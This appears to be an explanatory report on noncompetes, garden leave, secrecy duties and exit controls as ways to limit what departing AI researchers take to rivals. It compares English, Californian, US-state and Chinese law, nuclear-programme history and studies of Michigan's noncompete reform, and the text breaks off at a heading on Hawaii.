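# Noncompetes, Clearances and Exit Controls: Tools That Restrain What Departing Researchers Know, and Whether They Would Bind a Joint AI Project

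## What a departing researcher takes along, and who might hold it back

Employers and governments have several ways to limit what researchers do with their knowledge after they leave a job. A company can ask for a promise not to join a competitor, sue over stolen secrets, or withhold shares the researcher has not yet earned. A government can impose a duty of secrecy that outlasts the job, require a licence before anyone shares certain technical knowledge with a foreigner, or stop a person at the border. Nearly all of these tools are older than the AI industry, and lawmakers designed them for other trades.

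Noncompetes, clearances and exit controls matter to AI laboratories because much of a laboratory's knowledge is in its employees' heads, and employees change jobs. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, a double-digit percentage of the researchers at American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and pushing them out would only send the talent abroad. Some writers have proposed that several states build advanced AI together. The staff of such a joint project would come from many countries, possibly including rival ones, and most of them would eventually go home or move to a third country, where a promise signed under the project's rules might have little force.

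### Files, secrets and know-how

A departing researcher could most obviously take files, including code, hardware designs and, above all, model weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights has a working model. US prosecutors won a conviction against a former Google engineer for stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets, including custom chip designs, for China's benefit. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) cites the case in its discussion of insiders. Copying on that scale leaves records that an employer can look for.

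Specific secrets are harder to guard because a person can remember them without writing anything down. Buck gives the example of the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how best to divide a training budget between a bigger model and more data, in *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. People at Anthropic and OpenAI knew these laws before Google DeepMind published them, and a departing researcher could have passed on the gist in a conversation. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge like this, which makes them hard to secure.

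Know-how is practical skill and judgement that a person carries in their head, so no employer can ask for it back. In a training run, the settings are a file and the best ratio of data to model size is a secret. Know-how is seeing on the third day that the run is going wrong and having a good idea what to try.

### What the bomb programmes showed

The best-known study of know-how in a dangerous technology, MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), argued that designing a nuclear bomb depends on tacit knowledge, which exists in people and not in equations or diagrams. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definitions. Explicit knowledge is whatever people can put into words or symbols and pass on impersonally, in a document or a computer file. Tacit knowledge is what nobody has put into that form, and perhaps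 nobody could. For example, most people can ride a bicycle, but few can explain how.

Part of their evidence comes from Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised his colleague Edward Teller not to go there because the job would be too easy, according to *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, the pair's newspaper summary of the study. Los Alamos ended up needing several thousand people. Decades later, American designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they insisted in interviews that the programs did not replace judgement. The United States then had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers.

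The rest of the evidence comes from states that tried to copy the American design. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British mission at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Even with Stalin's full backing, the Soviet team took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to build the original. The team's leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people but needed many times that number. MacKenzie recounts in *Knowing Machines* that Soviet engineers had to work out for themselves how to cast large, even blocks of high explosive.

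Britain's case is closer to that of a departing researcher, because more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. They had to leave their written records there, so they wrote a manual from memory. They could list the bomb's components and explain its principle, but none of them knew how to make a crucible that would hold molten plutonium without reacting with it. A 1944 plan projected fewer than 400 staff for all of Britain's atomic research, including reactors. By the start of 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000 people outside its industrial workforce, over 1,000 of them on weapons. Britain's attempt to copy the bomb took five years and produced a different design.

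So each veteran knew only part of what the laboratory knew, and even twenty of them together left large gaps. It is less clear how much their knowledge was worth. The British programme, with twenty veterans, took a year longer than the one that had only a spy's papers. MacKenzie reasonably attributes the delay partly to a shortage of money for plutonium and to other departments that would not release skilled staff, but this means the dates can't show how much difference the veterans made. He also concedes that the first tests of the foreign programmes all seem to have worked, which counts against a strong version of the argument. The two researchers never ruled out that someone willing to take short cuts could build a crude device fairly quickly.

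Only some of this carries over to training large language models. An AI laboratory makes software, which can be copied exactly, and the code that launches a training run fully describes it. More of the knowledge therefore sits in files than it did at Los Alamos, where people also had to cast explosives. The nearest equivalent to plutonium is computing power. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied what explained the scores of 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. At the frontier, computing power accounted for 80–90% of performance. Company-specific methods explained 14–18% of the differences across all models.

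A researcher who joins a laboratory without the necessary chips therefore cannot bring it a frontier model. Methods still matter a great deal below the frontier, where some developers of smaller models needed up to 61 times less computing power than others for the same result. Know-how is probably worth most to a rival that has competent staff and too few chips. Mertens and colleagues also found that two models from the same company could differ more than 40-fold in efficiency, which hints that knowing a company's methods does not guarantee an efficient model. This is only a hint, because differences within a company also reflect specialised models, and differences between companies partly reflect datasets, which a researcher cannot memorise.

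### How fast the knowledge ages

Shelf life is the time it takes for a piece of know-how to lose half its value to a rival. Suppose, as an illustration, that the value halves every h months. After T months, the know-how is worth 2^(−T/h) of what it was worth on the day the researcher left. A restraint that keeps it from the rival for T months therefore withholds 1 − 2^(−T/h) of its starting value.

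| Length of restraint (T) | h = 6 months | h = 12 months | h = 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 29% | 16% | 8% |
| 6 months | 50% | 29% | 16% |
| 12 months | 75% | 50% | 29% |
| 24 months | 94% | 75% | 50% |

Only the ratio of T to h matters. Withholding 90% of the value takes about 3.3 shelf lives, which is 20 months if h is six months and 40 months if h is twelve. Real knowledge will not decay this smoothly. A secret like the Chinchilla result keeps most of its value until a rival finds it or someone publishes it, and then loses nearly all of it at once. The judgement a researcher has gained from overseeing several large training runs may last for years.

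Nobody has measured h for AI know-how. The nearest evidence is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind closed ones, because their developers mostly work without the leading companies' secrets. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. In cyber capabilities the gap was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government estimate of four to seven months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

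If outsiders can match a model within four to ten months, the secrets behind it probably lose most of their value in well under a year. But as Buck notes, open-weight developers probably trained their models partly on the outputs of closed ones, so their scores may have caught up sooner than their methods. His median guess is that a job inside a leading company is worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. He was asking what helps an outsider make AI safer, however, and a rival would care more about training methods. Some secrets have also lasted longer than his estimate. OpenAI kept its first reasoning model, o1, quiet for ten months.

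*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that advances through its own research and through knowledge that diffuses from the leader, with diffusion shrinking as the gap closes. It uses estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the leader is four to eight months ahead and that the follower would take about twelve months to catch up if the leader stopped. In the simplest version, where the follower's own research speed stays constant, diffusion supplies about 80% of the follower's initial speed if the lead is six months, 94% if it is four months and 58% if it is eight. These shares depend on assumed inputs and combine papers, leaks, imitation and hiring, but they suggest that a leader who could close every channel would slow its rivals a lot. How much of the diffusion comes from people changing jobs is unknown.

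### When agents do part of the research

AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, now do some of the research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that in October the company's agents finished, without help, 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks also changed, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out, so stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could both have contributed to the rise. The agents mostly write code, run evaluations and fix infrastructure, and high-level planning was still a small part of their activity in September, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*.

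AI agents lower the value of one part of a departing researcher's know-how, because any laboratory with good agents can now buy much of the implementation skill it once had to hire. Judgement about what to try is still scarce, but that may not last. OpenAI's staff complained about the agents' research judgement and credited people with the sampled ideas behind the GPT-6 Astra model, but said that the company's agent Codex had helped generate key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Departing researchers also lose access to their old laboratory's agents. In OpenAI's survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents.

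Some know-how may end up in files. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) presents evidence that language models can extract tacit knowledge from experts' behaviour and pass it to novices. A laboratory that records how its best people direct their agents could keep more of their skill when they leave, but a thief who took those records would also get more of it.

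AI assistance could shorten or lengthen the shelf life of what a departing researcher knows. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (range 1.5 to 2.8). It thought AI assistance was the likely main cause. If the whole field sped up that much, a shelf life of 12 months would shrink to a little over six, and a one-year restraint would withhold 73% of the value instead of 50%. But if one company pulls ahead and keeps its best models for internal use, which Buck thinks possible, rivals could take longer to make the same discoveries, so a leaver's knowledge would stay valuable longer.

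### Where a tool can act

One way to limit what a departing researcher passes on is to restrict their next job. A noncompete is a promise not to work for a competitor for a set time after leaving. Garden leave is a period in which the old employer keeps paying the researcher, who may not work for anyone. An employer can use either without knowing what the researcher knows, but both block harmless work as well as harmful work.

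Other tools restrict the use of information. Trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because it is secret, provided its holder takes reasonable steps to protect it. A secrecy agreement is a signed promise not to disclose protected information, and it usually continues after the job ends. Many people sign one along with a security clearance, a government's decision that a person may have access to classified information. Under export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country counts as an export, known as a deemed export. All of these tools depend on somebody noticing the disclosure, which is much easier when a researcher steals a design than when they give good advice in a meeting.

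Employers can also use pay to discourage researchers from leaving, which is a milder restraint. Vesting is the schedule by which promised shares or pay become the employee's own. Under a forfeiture for competition, an employee who joins a competitor loses deferred pay but is still free to leave. A rich enough rival can make up the loss. A state can require exit approval, meaning official permission before each trip abroad, or impose an exit ban, which border officers enforce against a named person. China now applies such controls to leading AI staff.

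### The people in a joint project

A joint project is a frontier AI programme that several states run together. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes one for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. Its structure is based on Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network. Democratic countries would found the project and vote in proportion to their stakes, with the United States holding 52%. The US would run the daily work, and other members would have a say in a small number of decisions. Nobody could train frontier models outside the project, and it would have strong information security. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) presents Intelsat as a complement to the models that writers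 cite more often, the Manhattan Project and the physics laboratory CERN, because AGI would probably serve mainly commercial purposes. One reader, commenting on the forum version of that paper, thought that keeping the technology from spreading out of a multilateral project would be hard, if not impossible, and that this alone could make the idea fail.

People could work in such a project under four arrangements. A secondee is on loan from a home laboratory or government, which remains the employer. A direct employee has a contract with the international organisation itself. A contractor's employee works for a company in one member state. A visitor comes for a few weeks or months and may have signed little beyond the site rules. Four colleagues could therefore learn the same things but owe confidentiality to four different parties. Each also has a home state, the one they come from and would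 normally return to, which may welcome what they learned.

Each tool can be judged by whom it binds, how long it lasts compared with how long the person's knowledge stays useful, where anyone can enforce it once the person has gone home or to a third country, and whether it covers files, specific secrets or know-how. A rule about documents would have covered the papers that Fuchs took out of Los Alamos, but not the manual that the British team wrote from memory.

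## Noncompete agreements and paid leave before a new job

A twelve-month noncompete is void in San Francisco, may be enforceable in London, and is half the legal maximum length in Beijing.

### From the clause to the court

A noncompete clause in an employment contract sets a period, describes the competitors or the kind of work it covers, and sometimes names a geographic area. In a British survey, most employees with such a clause knew about it before they signed, but few of those negotiated its terms, as the Department for Business and Trade reported in its *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses* (2025).

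When an employee resigns to join a rival, the employer's lawyers usually start with a letter that cites the noncompete clause and asks for an undertaking, a formal promise to comply with it. Many people probably give way at this stage, even if the clause would fail in court. About half the respondents in the same survey thought their employer would be likely to enforce the clause, and in England the loser of a lawsuit generally pays the winner's legal costs.

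If the employee refuses, the employer asks a court for an injunction, an order not to start the new job. Employers want an injunction more than money because it is very hard to put a price on what a rival learned from a new colleague. A full trial can take longer than the clause lasts, so the dispute is mostly over an interim injunction, which applies until the trial. An English judge asks whether there is a serious issue to try, whether money could make up for the harm, and which side would suffer more from a wrong decision. If the interim injunction would last for most of the clause's term, the judge also considers how likely the employer is to win. The employer normally has to promise to compensate the employee if the injunction proves to be a mistake.

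At trial the court applies its own country's test for whether the clause is valid, and then either holds the employee to the rest of the period or releases them from it. The two sides often settle before trial, for instance by agreeing on a later starting date. An employee who ignores an injunction is in contempt of court, which in England can mean a fine or up to two years in prison. The employer never has to show that the researcher has disclosed anything.

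### Garden leave

An employee on garden leave has given notice but is still employed. They stay on the payroll and owe the employer loyalty until the notice runs out, but have no work to do and no access to the office or its systems. A noncompete applies after the job ends and bars the former employee only from competing. In England, the former employer does not have to pay them during that time. Because garden leave is paid, a laboratory that pays a researcher £500,000 a year would spend £250,000 to keep them idle for six months, which gives it a reason to reserve garden leave for people who know something valuable.

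If a job involves skills that need practice, an English employer generally needs a contract term allowing it to send the employee home on garden leave. A judge can refuse to enforce a leave that lasts longer than the employer's interests justify. Many firms use garden leave followed by a noncompete, and contracts often subtract the months of leave from the noncompete.

### California

California has voided noncompetes since 1872. Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code voids a contract to the extent that it restrains anyone from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business. For years, federal judges still allowed restraints that closed off only a small part of a market.

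In Edwards v. Arthur Andersen (2008), the California Supreme Court refused to make an exception for narrow noncompetes. Raymond Edwards, a tax manager at the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, had promised that for 18 months after leaving he would not do the same kind of work for clients he had recently served. When the firm collapsed after the Enron scandal, the bank HSBC bought part of its tax practice and offered him a job. To take it, he had to give up his claims against Andersen in exchange for release from the noncompete. He refused, and lost both his job and the offer. The court held that the noncompete was void, even though it left him free to serve nearly every taxpayer in the state. It did not decide whether an employer may use a restraint that is necessary to protect trade secrets, and lawyers still disagree about that.

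Two California laws that took effect in January 2024 went further. One wrote the Edwards ruling into the state code and required employers to tell staff by mid-February 2024 that their noncompetes were void. The other, section 16600.5, voids such clauses wherever and whenever the employee signed them, and bars employers from trying to enforce them even if the whole job was outside California. Employees, former employees and job applicants can sue for an injunction, damages and legal fees.

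One exception that matters for AI companies is that someone who sells a business, or all of their shares in it, may promise the buyer not to run a competing one in the area where the business operated. A start-up founder who sells to a larger laboratory can therefore be bound by a valid noncompete, while the engineers who come along as ordinary employees are not. A company that hires a start-up's founders without such a sale cannot rely on the exception.

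Garden leave is also a weak tool in California, where most employees can quit without notice. A San Francisco laboratory that wants to keep a researcher has to rely on pay or trade secret law.

### The rest of the United States

In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, adopted a rule that would have brought the whole country closer to California by banning new noncompetes for nearly all workers and cancelling existing ones except those of senior executives. The FTC expected the rule to lead to 8,500 more new businesses a year and raise average earnings by $524 per worker. A federal judge in Texas set it aside in August 2024, shortly before it was due to take effect, ruling that the commission had no authority to make it. The FTC appealed, but dropped the appeal in September 2025 under new leadership. It then opened a public inquiry into noncompetes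 and said it would challenge abusive ones case by case. No general federal ban is in force, so state law decides whether a noncompete is enforceable.

States have moved in both directions on noncompetes. North Dakota and Oklahoma have long banned them, Minnesota banned new ones in July 2023, and Wyoming restricted them in July 2025, with exceptions for executives and for protecting trade secrets. The Department for Business and Trade notes that Washington, the home of Microsoft and Amazon, voided them in 2025 for employees who earned less than about $123,000 a year. Most AI researchers earn more than that, so the threshold doesn't protect them.

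A 2018 Massachusetts law takes a middle course, limiting most noncompetes to twelve months and requiring the employer to pay at least half the employee's salary during that period or provide something else both sides have agreed on.

Florida went the other way in 2025 with its CHOICE Act, which lets employers hold employees who earn more than twice the average wage in their county to a noncompete or paid garden leave for up to four years. A judge who receives a proper request must issue an injunction, and the employee then has to show by clear and convincing evidence that it should not stand. In most states the employer has to persuade the judge that the restraint is needed, so Florida has reversed the burden for highly paid employees, including AI researchers.

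### England and the DeepMind clauses

Under English law, a noncompete is unenforceable unless the employer shows that it protects a legitimate business interest and is reasonable in scope, duration and geographical area, according to *Restrictive covenants and reform*, a summary by the law firm Ward Hadaway. Judges developed this test, and no statute sets a maximum length. In practice, courts would accept more than twelve months only in exceptional cases, according to the government's working paper.

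An employer has a legitimate interest in protecting its secrets and customer connections, but not in the general skill an employee has acquired. The House of Lords relied on this distinction in Herbert Morris v Saxelby (1916), when it refused to let a maker of lifting machinery keep an engineer out of its trade for seven years. So an AI laboratory cannot justify a noncompete by saying that a researcher is good at training models. It has to point to secrets, such as an unpublished method or the results of failed experiments, and argue that nobody outside the rival could tell whether the researcher was using them. The Court of Appeal accepted a similar argument in Littlewoods v Harris (1977), when it upheld a twelve-month clause against an executive of a mail-order company. If the laboratory succeeds, the clause also keeps the researcher's know-how from the rival, but only as a side effect.

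Google DeepMind, which is based in London, uses such clauses. Business Insider reported in April 2025, citing former employees, that people who worked on Gemini models had six-month noncompetes and that some senior researchers had year-long ones. Some of them were paid for the whole period. Google replied that its contracts were in line with market standards and that it used noncompetes selectively because the work was sensitive.

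Critics object to noncompetes partly because the field moves quickly. One former employee said that hardly anyone would hire a person who could only start in a year. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that staff contacted him every week in despair about their notice periods and noncompetes, and called the contracts an abuse of power. *Great Britain plans to scrap the noncompete rules that angered AI start-ups* (Sizov, 2026, in Ukrainian) reports that in September 2026 Inherent Labs, a start-up founded by DeepMind alumni, published an open letter against noncompetes, long notice periods and garden leave, signed by 20 founders.

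Google's defence is fairly strong for the six-month clauses. Six months is a typical length in Britain, and outsiders seem to need about that long to match a frontier model. The year-long clauses are more doubtful, because if a secret loses most of its value within ten months, a researcher could argue that the clause lasts longer than the secret it protects. Google could answer that a senior researcher also knows the company's plans, which stay valuable for longer than any one method. There seems to be no published judgment on a frontier laboratory's noncompete, so neither side can be sure how an English judge would rule.

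Google would also risk losing the whole noncompete by choosing the longer period, because the clause fails if an English court finds twelve months too long. The court can strike words out of a clause, as the Supreme Court did in Tillman v Egon Zehnder (2019), but it cannot rewrite "twelve months" as "six".

### What the British government has decided

British governments have repeatedly reviewed noncompetes without changing the rules. A 2016 review found them a valuable and necessary tool, according to CMS's *UK Government re-opens the potential for legislating on employee non-compete clauses*. A consultation that began in 2020 proposed either making employers pay workers during a noncompete or banning noncompetes. In May 2023 the government rejected both options and promised a three-month limit, but never introduced it.

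The working paper of November 2025 started again. By its estimate, around 5 million employees in Great Britain have a noncompete, typically for about six months. It listed four main options:

- **A limit on length.** Three months is the main candidate. The limit could depend on company size, for example three months for firms with more than 250 employees and six for smaller ones.
- **A complete ban.**
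- **A ban below a salary threshold.** One possible threshold is £125,140 a year, the point at which the highest rate of income tax begins.
- **A combination.** Clauses below the threshold would be void, and those above it could last three months at most.

The options would affect AI researchers differently. A salary threshold alone would not help the best-paid ones, and the paper acknowledges that this would lose some of the benefit to innovation. The combined option would cover them, and the paper mentions AI as a sector where it would help. A limit by company size would favour start-ups, which could hire from DeepMind after three months and hold their own staff for six. A limit could also backfire, because employers and workers might assume that a three-month clause is always valid, and hardly anyone would go to court over so short a clause, so people would comply.

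The list leaves out compulsory pay, although the paper notes that France, Germany and Italy all require it. That is a pity, because an employer that had to pay for every month of a noncompete would think harder about whom to restrain.

In February 2026 Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, backed the combined option in its reply to the working paper. It called noncompetes a broad and often blunt restriction, and named confidentiality agreements and paid notice periods as more targeted alternatives. It did not support a blanket ban, reasoning that the arguments that noncompetes encourage innovation are more likely to hold for highly paid jobs, and that well-paid people can better afford three months without salary. It also cited survey evidence that 62% of businesses with noncompetes already use garden leave, other restrictive clauses or both. The financial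 industry opposed the reforms. TheCityUK, a lobby group for large financial firms, warned in its response, *Long term competitiveness* (2026), that they could undermine the government's aims of labour mobility and innovation.

The government has since decided to act but has not decided how. *City warns Burnham against scrapping non-compete clauses entirely* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told an audience in Manchester on 9 October 2026 that noncompetes had "gone too far". He promised legislation to stop them being a barrier to hiring for promising start-ups and growing firms, but gave no scope or timetable. Some headlines announced a ban, including Tech.eu's *UK to ban non-compete clauses, marking boon for startup and scaleups* (2026), but the speech would also fit a three-month limit or an exemption for people who join small companies. *Legislation on Non-Compete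 Clauses* (2026), a note from the barristers' chambers 11KBW, found it clear that the government would act but not what it would do. The Budget later that month gave employers little more clarity, according to Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*. Until Parliament passes an act, the judges' reasonableness test applies.

Even a complete ban might not let researchers start new jobs quickly. City law firms already have alternatives ready, and Ward-Brennan (2026), in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, expects employers to turn to longer garden leave. Campaigners for a ban accept the point. In *The Debate*, edited by Moloney (2026), one of them cited a survey of 400 leaders of fast-growing British companies, in which 87% called noncompetes a hurdle to hiring and 79% said the same of long notice periods. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has said that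 the government will look at notice periods too. If it leaves them unchanged, DeepMind could replace a six-month noncompete with six months' notice, and the main difference would be that every departing researcher was paid during the wait.

### China

Chinese law allows longer noncompetes than English courts usually do, but requires the employer to pay monthly compensation. Under the Labor Contract Law, in force since 2008, a company may impose a noncompete on senior managers, senior technical staff and others with a duty of confidentiality for up to two years after the job ends. The contract can set a sum that the employee owes for breaking the noncompete, so the company need not prove its loss.

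Under Supreme People's Court rules, an employee who has kept to a noncompete that names no compensation can claim 30% of their average monthly wage over the last twelve months of the job, or the local minimum wage if that is higher, for each month of the noncompete. The rules also let the employee ask a court to end the noncompete if the company fails to pay for three months. The company can cancel the noncompete, but owes three extra months of compensation if the employee asks for it. Even if an employee pays the agreed sum for a breach, the company can hold them to the noncompete for the rest of its term. Labour ministry guidance from September 2025 recommends compensation of at least 30% of the old wage, and at least 50% if the noncompete lasts more than a year.

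A dispute goes to a labour arbitration panel first and then to the courts. Paying half of a 2 million yuan annual salary for two years would cost an AI laboratory 2 million yuan, which is little compared with the cost of a large training run.

The table compares the longest restraint an ordinary researcher might face in each place. The last column gives the share of the starting value of the researcher's know-how that a rival would miss out on, assuming for illustration that this value halves every six months.

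| Place | Longest likely restraint | Pay during it | Share of value withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | None | Not applicable | 0% |
| Massachusetts | 12 months | Half of salary, or another agreed benefit | 75% |
| Florida, high earners | 4 years | Required for garden leave only | Over 99% |
| England now | About 12 months | Not required | 75% |
| England with a three-month limit | 3 months | Not required | 29% |
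| China | 2 years | Monthly, 30% of wage by default | 94% |

These are upper limits for a restraint that somebody enforces. They do not cover a researcher who moves to a country where the old employer cannot enforce it.

### A London researcher with an offer from San Francisco

Suppose a senior researcher lives in London and works for a laboratory there. Her contract is governed by English law and includes three months' notice and a twelve-month noncompete. A laboratory in San Francisco wants her to start next month, and she already has the right to work in the United States.

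Her notice period is the first obstacle, because starting next month would breach it whether or not the noncompete is enforceable. An English judge cannot force her to work, but can stop her from working for a competitor during the notice period if her employer keeps paying her. If the full noncompete then follows, she cannot start for 15 months, or for 12 if the contract subtracts paid leave during notice (garden leave) from the noncompete.

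The employer would naturally sue in the High Court in London. Under the Civil Jurisdiction and Judgments Act 1982, an employer may sue an employee only in the part of the United Kingdom where she is domiciled, so it should sue before she moves to California. Once she has settled there, its right to sue her in London is open to dispute. The High Court would apply English law, because the contract specifies it and she habitually worked in England, and would give little weight to California's policy.

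The employer could ask for an interim injunction within days, followed by a quick trial. To win, it would need evidence that she knows particular secrets the San Francisco laboratory could use. She would reply that twelve months is too long because much of what she knows is general skill and the rest will be stale within months. If she wins, she can leave after her notice period and recover most of her legal costs. I would guess that they settle, with her starting after six months or so, possibly on work far from her old project.

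The researcher could also sue first, in San Francisco. Section 16600.5 allows her to ask the court to declare the noncompete void, bar its enforcement, and award damages and legal fees. Application Group v. Hunter Group (1998) also helps her, because a California appeals court refused in that case to apply a Maryland noncompete to an employee whom a California company had recruited from outside the state. A California court probably has power over her employer if it is a California company or has a large business there, but may not if her contract is with a separate English subsidiary.

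Even winning in San Francisco would not end the London case. In Advanced Bionics v. Medtronic (2002), the California Supreme Court held that, despite the state's strong policy against noncompetes, a judge should not have ordered a company to stop suing over one in a Minnesota court. Courts elsewhere do not consider themselves bound by that policy. Michael Hermalyn, an executive at the betting company DraftKings, moved to California to join a rival and relied on the 2024 law. The federal appeals court in Boston applied Massachusetts law instead, and in 2024 upheld an injunction barring him from competing anywhere in the United States, including California.

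That injunction came from an American federal court, whose orders, unlike an English court's, apply in every state. California's statute on foreign judgments covers awards of money, not injunctions, so the London employer would have to persuade a California judge to restrain her, and the judge would almost certainly refuse. If she is already in San Francisco, with no plans to return and little property in England, she can probably keep working. Researchers who left a joint project for a home state whose courts were unlikely to enforce noncompetes would be in a similar position.

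The employer would still have some leverage. She would risk punishment for contempt whenever she visited England. The old employer could also sue the new laboratory for inducing her to break her contract. OpenAI and Anthropic both have London offices, and an English court can reach a company with staff and assets in the city far more easily than a researcher in California.

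## What studies show when noncompetes are enforced or banned

Most disputes over noncompetes never reach a judgment, so court records cannot show how many people stay in a job because of a clause they signed. Economists have mostly studied this in the United States, where a clause can be binding in one state and void in another, and states sometimes change their rules.

### California against Massachusetts

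In 1999 the law professor Ronald Gilson argued that Silicon Valley overtook Route 128, Boston's technology belt, because California does not enforce noncompetes. Californian engineers could take what they knew to a rival or start their own company, while employers in Massachusetts could stop theirs from doing so. Gilson called the Californian rule a historical accident, the product of hurried lawmaking in the state's early days. This matters for his argument because it means the industry did not create the rule that is supposed to explain its success.

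Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006) used the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of American households, to study job changes in the computer industry in the top 20 metropolitan areas. They found that workers in California changed employers within their region more often than workers elsewhere. But they warned that they had no direct evidence that noncompete law was the cause and could not rule out local culture, as Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008) point out in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*. Comparing places at one time can't separate the law's effect from California's other differences. A better test would use a state that changed its noncompete rule for reasons unrelated to its labour market.

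### Michigan changes its law by mistake

Michigan came close to a natural experiment. It had voided noncompetes since 1905, but in March 1985 its legislature passed an antitrust reform that repealed the statute containing the ban. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming found that more than twenty pages of legislative analysis never mentioned noncompetes as a motive, and lawyers practising in Michigan at the time told them the change was unexpected. The repeal probably had an immediate effect, because companies often put noncompetes into contracts even where courts will not enforce them.

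The researchers tracked job changes through patents, which name the inventor, the inventor's home town and usually the employer. They counted a move when an inventor's next patent belonged to a different company. They followed 98,468 inventors who had patented before the reform, either in Michigan or in one of ten states that did not enforce noncompetes during the study period. They compared the change in job moves in Michigan with the change in the other ten states so that national trends would cancel out.

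After the reform, Michigan inventors outside the car industry became 19.8% less likely to change employers, relative to inventors in the other states. The drop was larger for people whose skills were hard to use elsewhere, including inventors whose patents drew heavily on their own employer's earlier patents and those who worked in a narrow technical field. The published version of the study, *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), reports the same pattern. The draft explains it by comparing a C++ programmer, who can find work in many industries, with a speech recognition scientist, whose possible employers nearly all compete with the current one. A researcher who specialises in training frontier models is much more like the speech scientist.

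The 19.8% is an average over all these inventors, including those who had never signed a noncompete. If half of them had signed one and only those people reacted, the signers' moves would have fallen by about 40%. The effect may also have faded. Louis Rabaut, one of the Michigan lawyers, rated the enforceability of noncompetes at 1 out of 10 before the reform, 8 immediately afterwards, and between 4 and 6 once judges had tired of them. He said some employers had also become less keen on noncompetes, because the clauses kept them from hiring other companies' staff as well as protecting their own.

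### Where restrained inventors went

Inventors can also escape a noncompete by leaving the state. In *Regional disadvantage*, Marx, Singh and Fleming (2015) used the Michigan reform again to study moves to new employers in states that did not enforce noncompetes. Among Michigan inventors, the share of patents showing such a move rose from 0.24% before the reform to 0.32% after it. Among similar inventors in the ten comparison states, it fell from 0.20% to 0.13%. Relative to the change in the comparison states, the rate at which Michigan lost inventors to non-enforcing states roughly doubled.

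Where inventors moved is better evidence that noncompetes drove them out of Michigan than the rate at which they left. Relative to the comparison states, moves to states that did not enforce noncompetes rose, while moves to states that enforced them fell. A weak Michigan economy should have increased moves to both. The result also held with California excluded, so it did not depend on the pull of Silicon Valley. Ohio, a neighbouring state with a similar economy, showed no similar change. Companies also did not transfer more of their own inventors out of Michigan, which fits this explanation because a noncompete does not matter to someone who stays with the same employer.

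The same article describes an engineer at an internet search company in New York who accepted an offer from a competitor with an office nearby. His old employer threatened to sue, the competitor moved the job to its California office, and nobody went to court. A large AI company with offices in several countries could easily do the same.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The published percentages imply only about 50 moves among the 23,351 patents in the matched sample, perhaps 20 of them out of Michigan. Looser matching, which kept nearly all the Michigan patents, gave similar results. The researchers counted 1,527 moves out of Michigan between 1975 and 2005, and only 313 of those were to the ten states that did not enforce noncompetes.

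They also concluded that the best inventors were the most likely to leave. Among inventors with more than the median number of collaborators, the relative risk of leaving after the reform was 236% higher in Michigan than in the comparison states, compared with 37% higher for other inventors. The figures were 187% for inventors with highly cited patents and 46% for those without. The result for collaborators is more reliable, because the regressions no longer showed a larger effect for highly cited inventors when the researchers excluded California and Connecticut, where emigration had dropped sharply for reasons they could not identify. Well-connected people hear about more jobs and get more offers, as do senior AI researchers.

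Later studies disagree about how common such moves are. *Locked In* (Balasubramanian, Chang and colleagues, 2022) used payroll records from 30 states and found that people who began their careers in technology in states with stricter enforcement were more likely to move to another state without changing industry. However, *Innovation through Inventor Mobility* (Reinmuth and Rockall, 2023), which studied many changes in state law, reports in its summary no meaningful rise in migration between states. The two findings can both be right. Michigan went from a complete ban to fairly strict enforcement, whereas most later changes were small adjustments by courts, and few people would move because of one. A researcher choosing between a country that enforces a twelve-month noncompete and one that doesn't would be in a situation closer to the Michigan case.

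Inventors bound by noncompetes can also change fields. Mueller (2022) found that inventors whom noncompetes pushed into another industry became 30% less productive, while those who switched without such pressure became 16% more productive. An employer that wants to keep know-how from rivals would count the forced move as a success, although some of the inventor's skill goes unused.

### Hawaii bans noncompetes for technology workers

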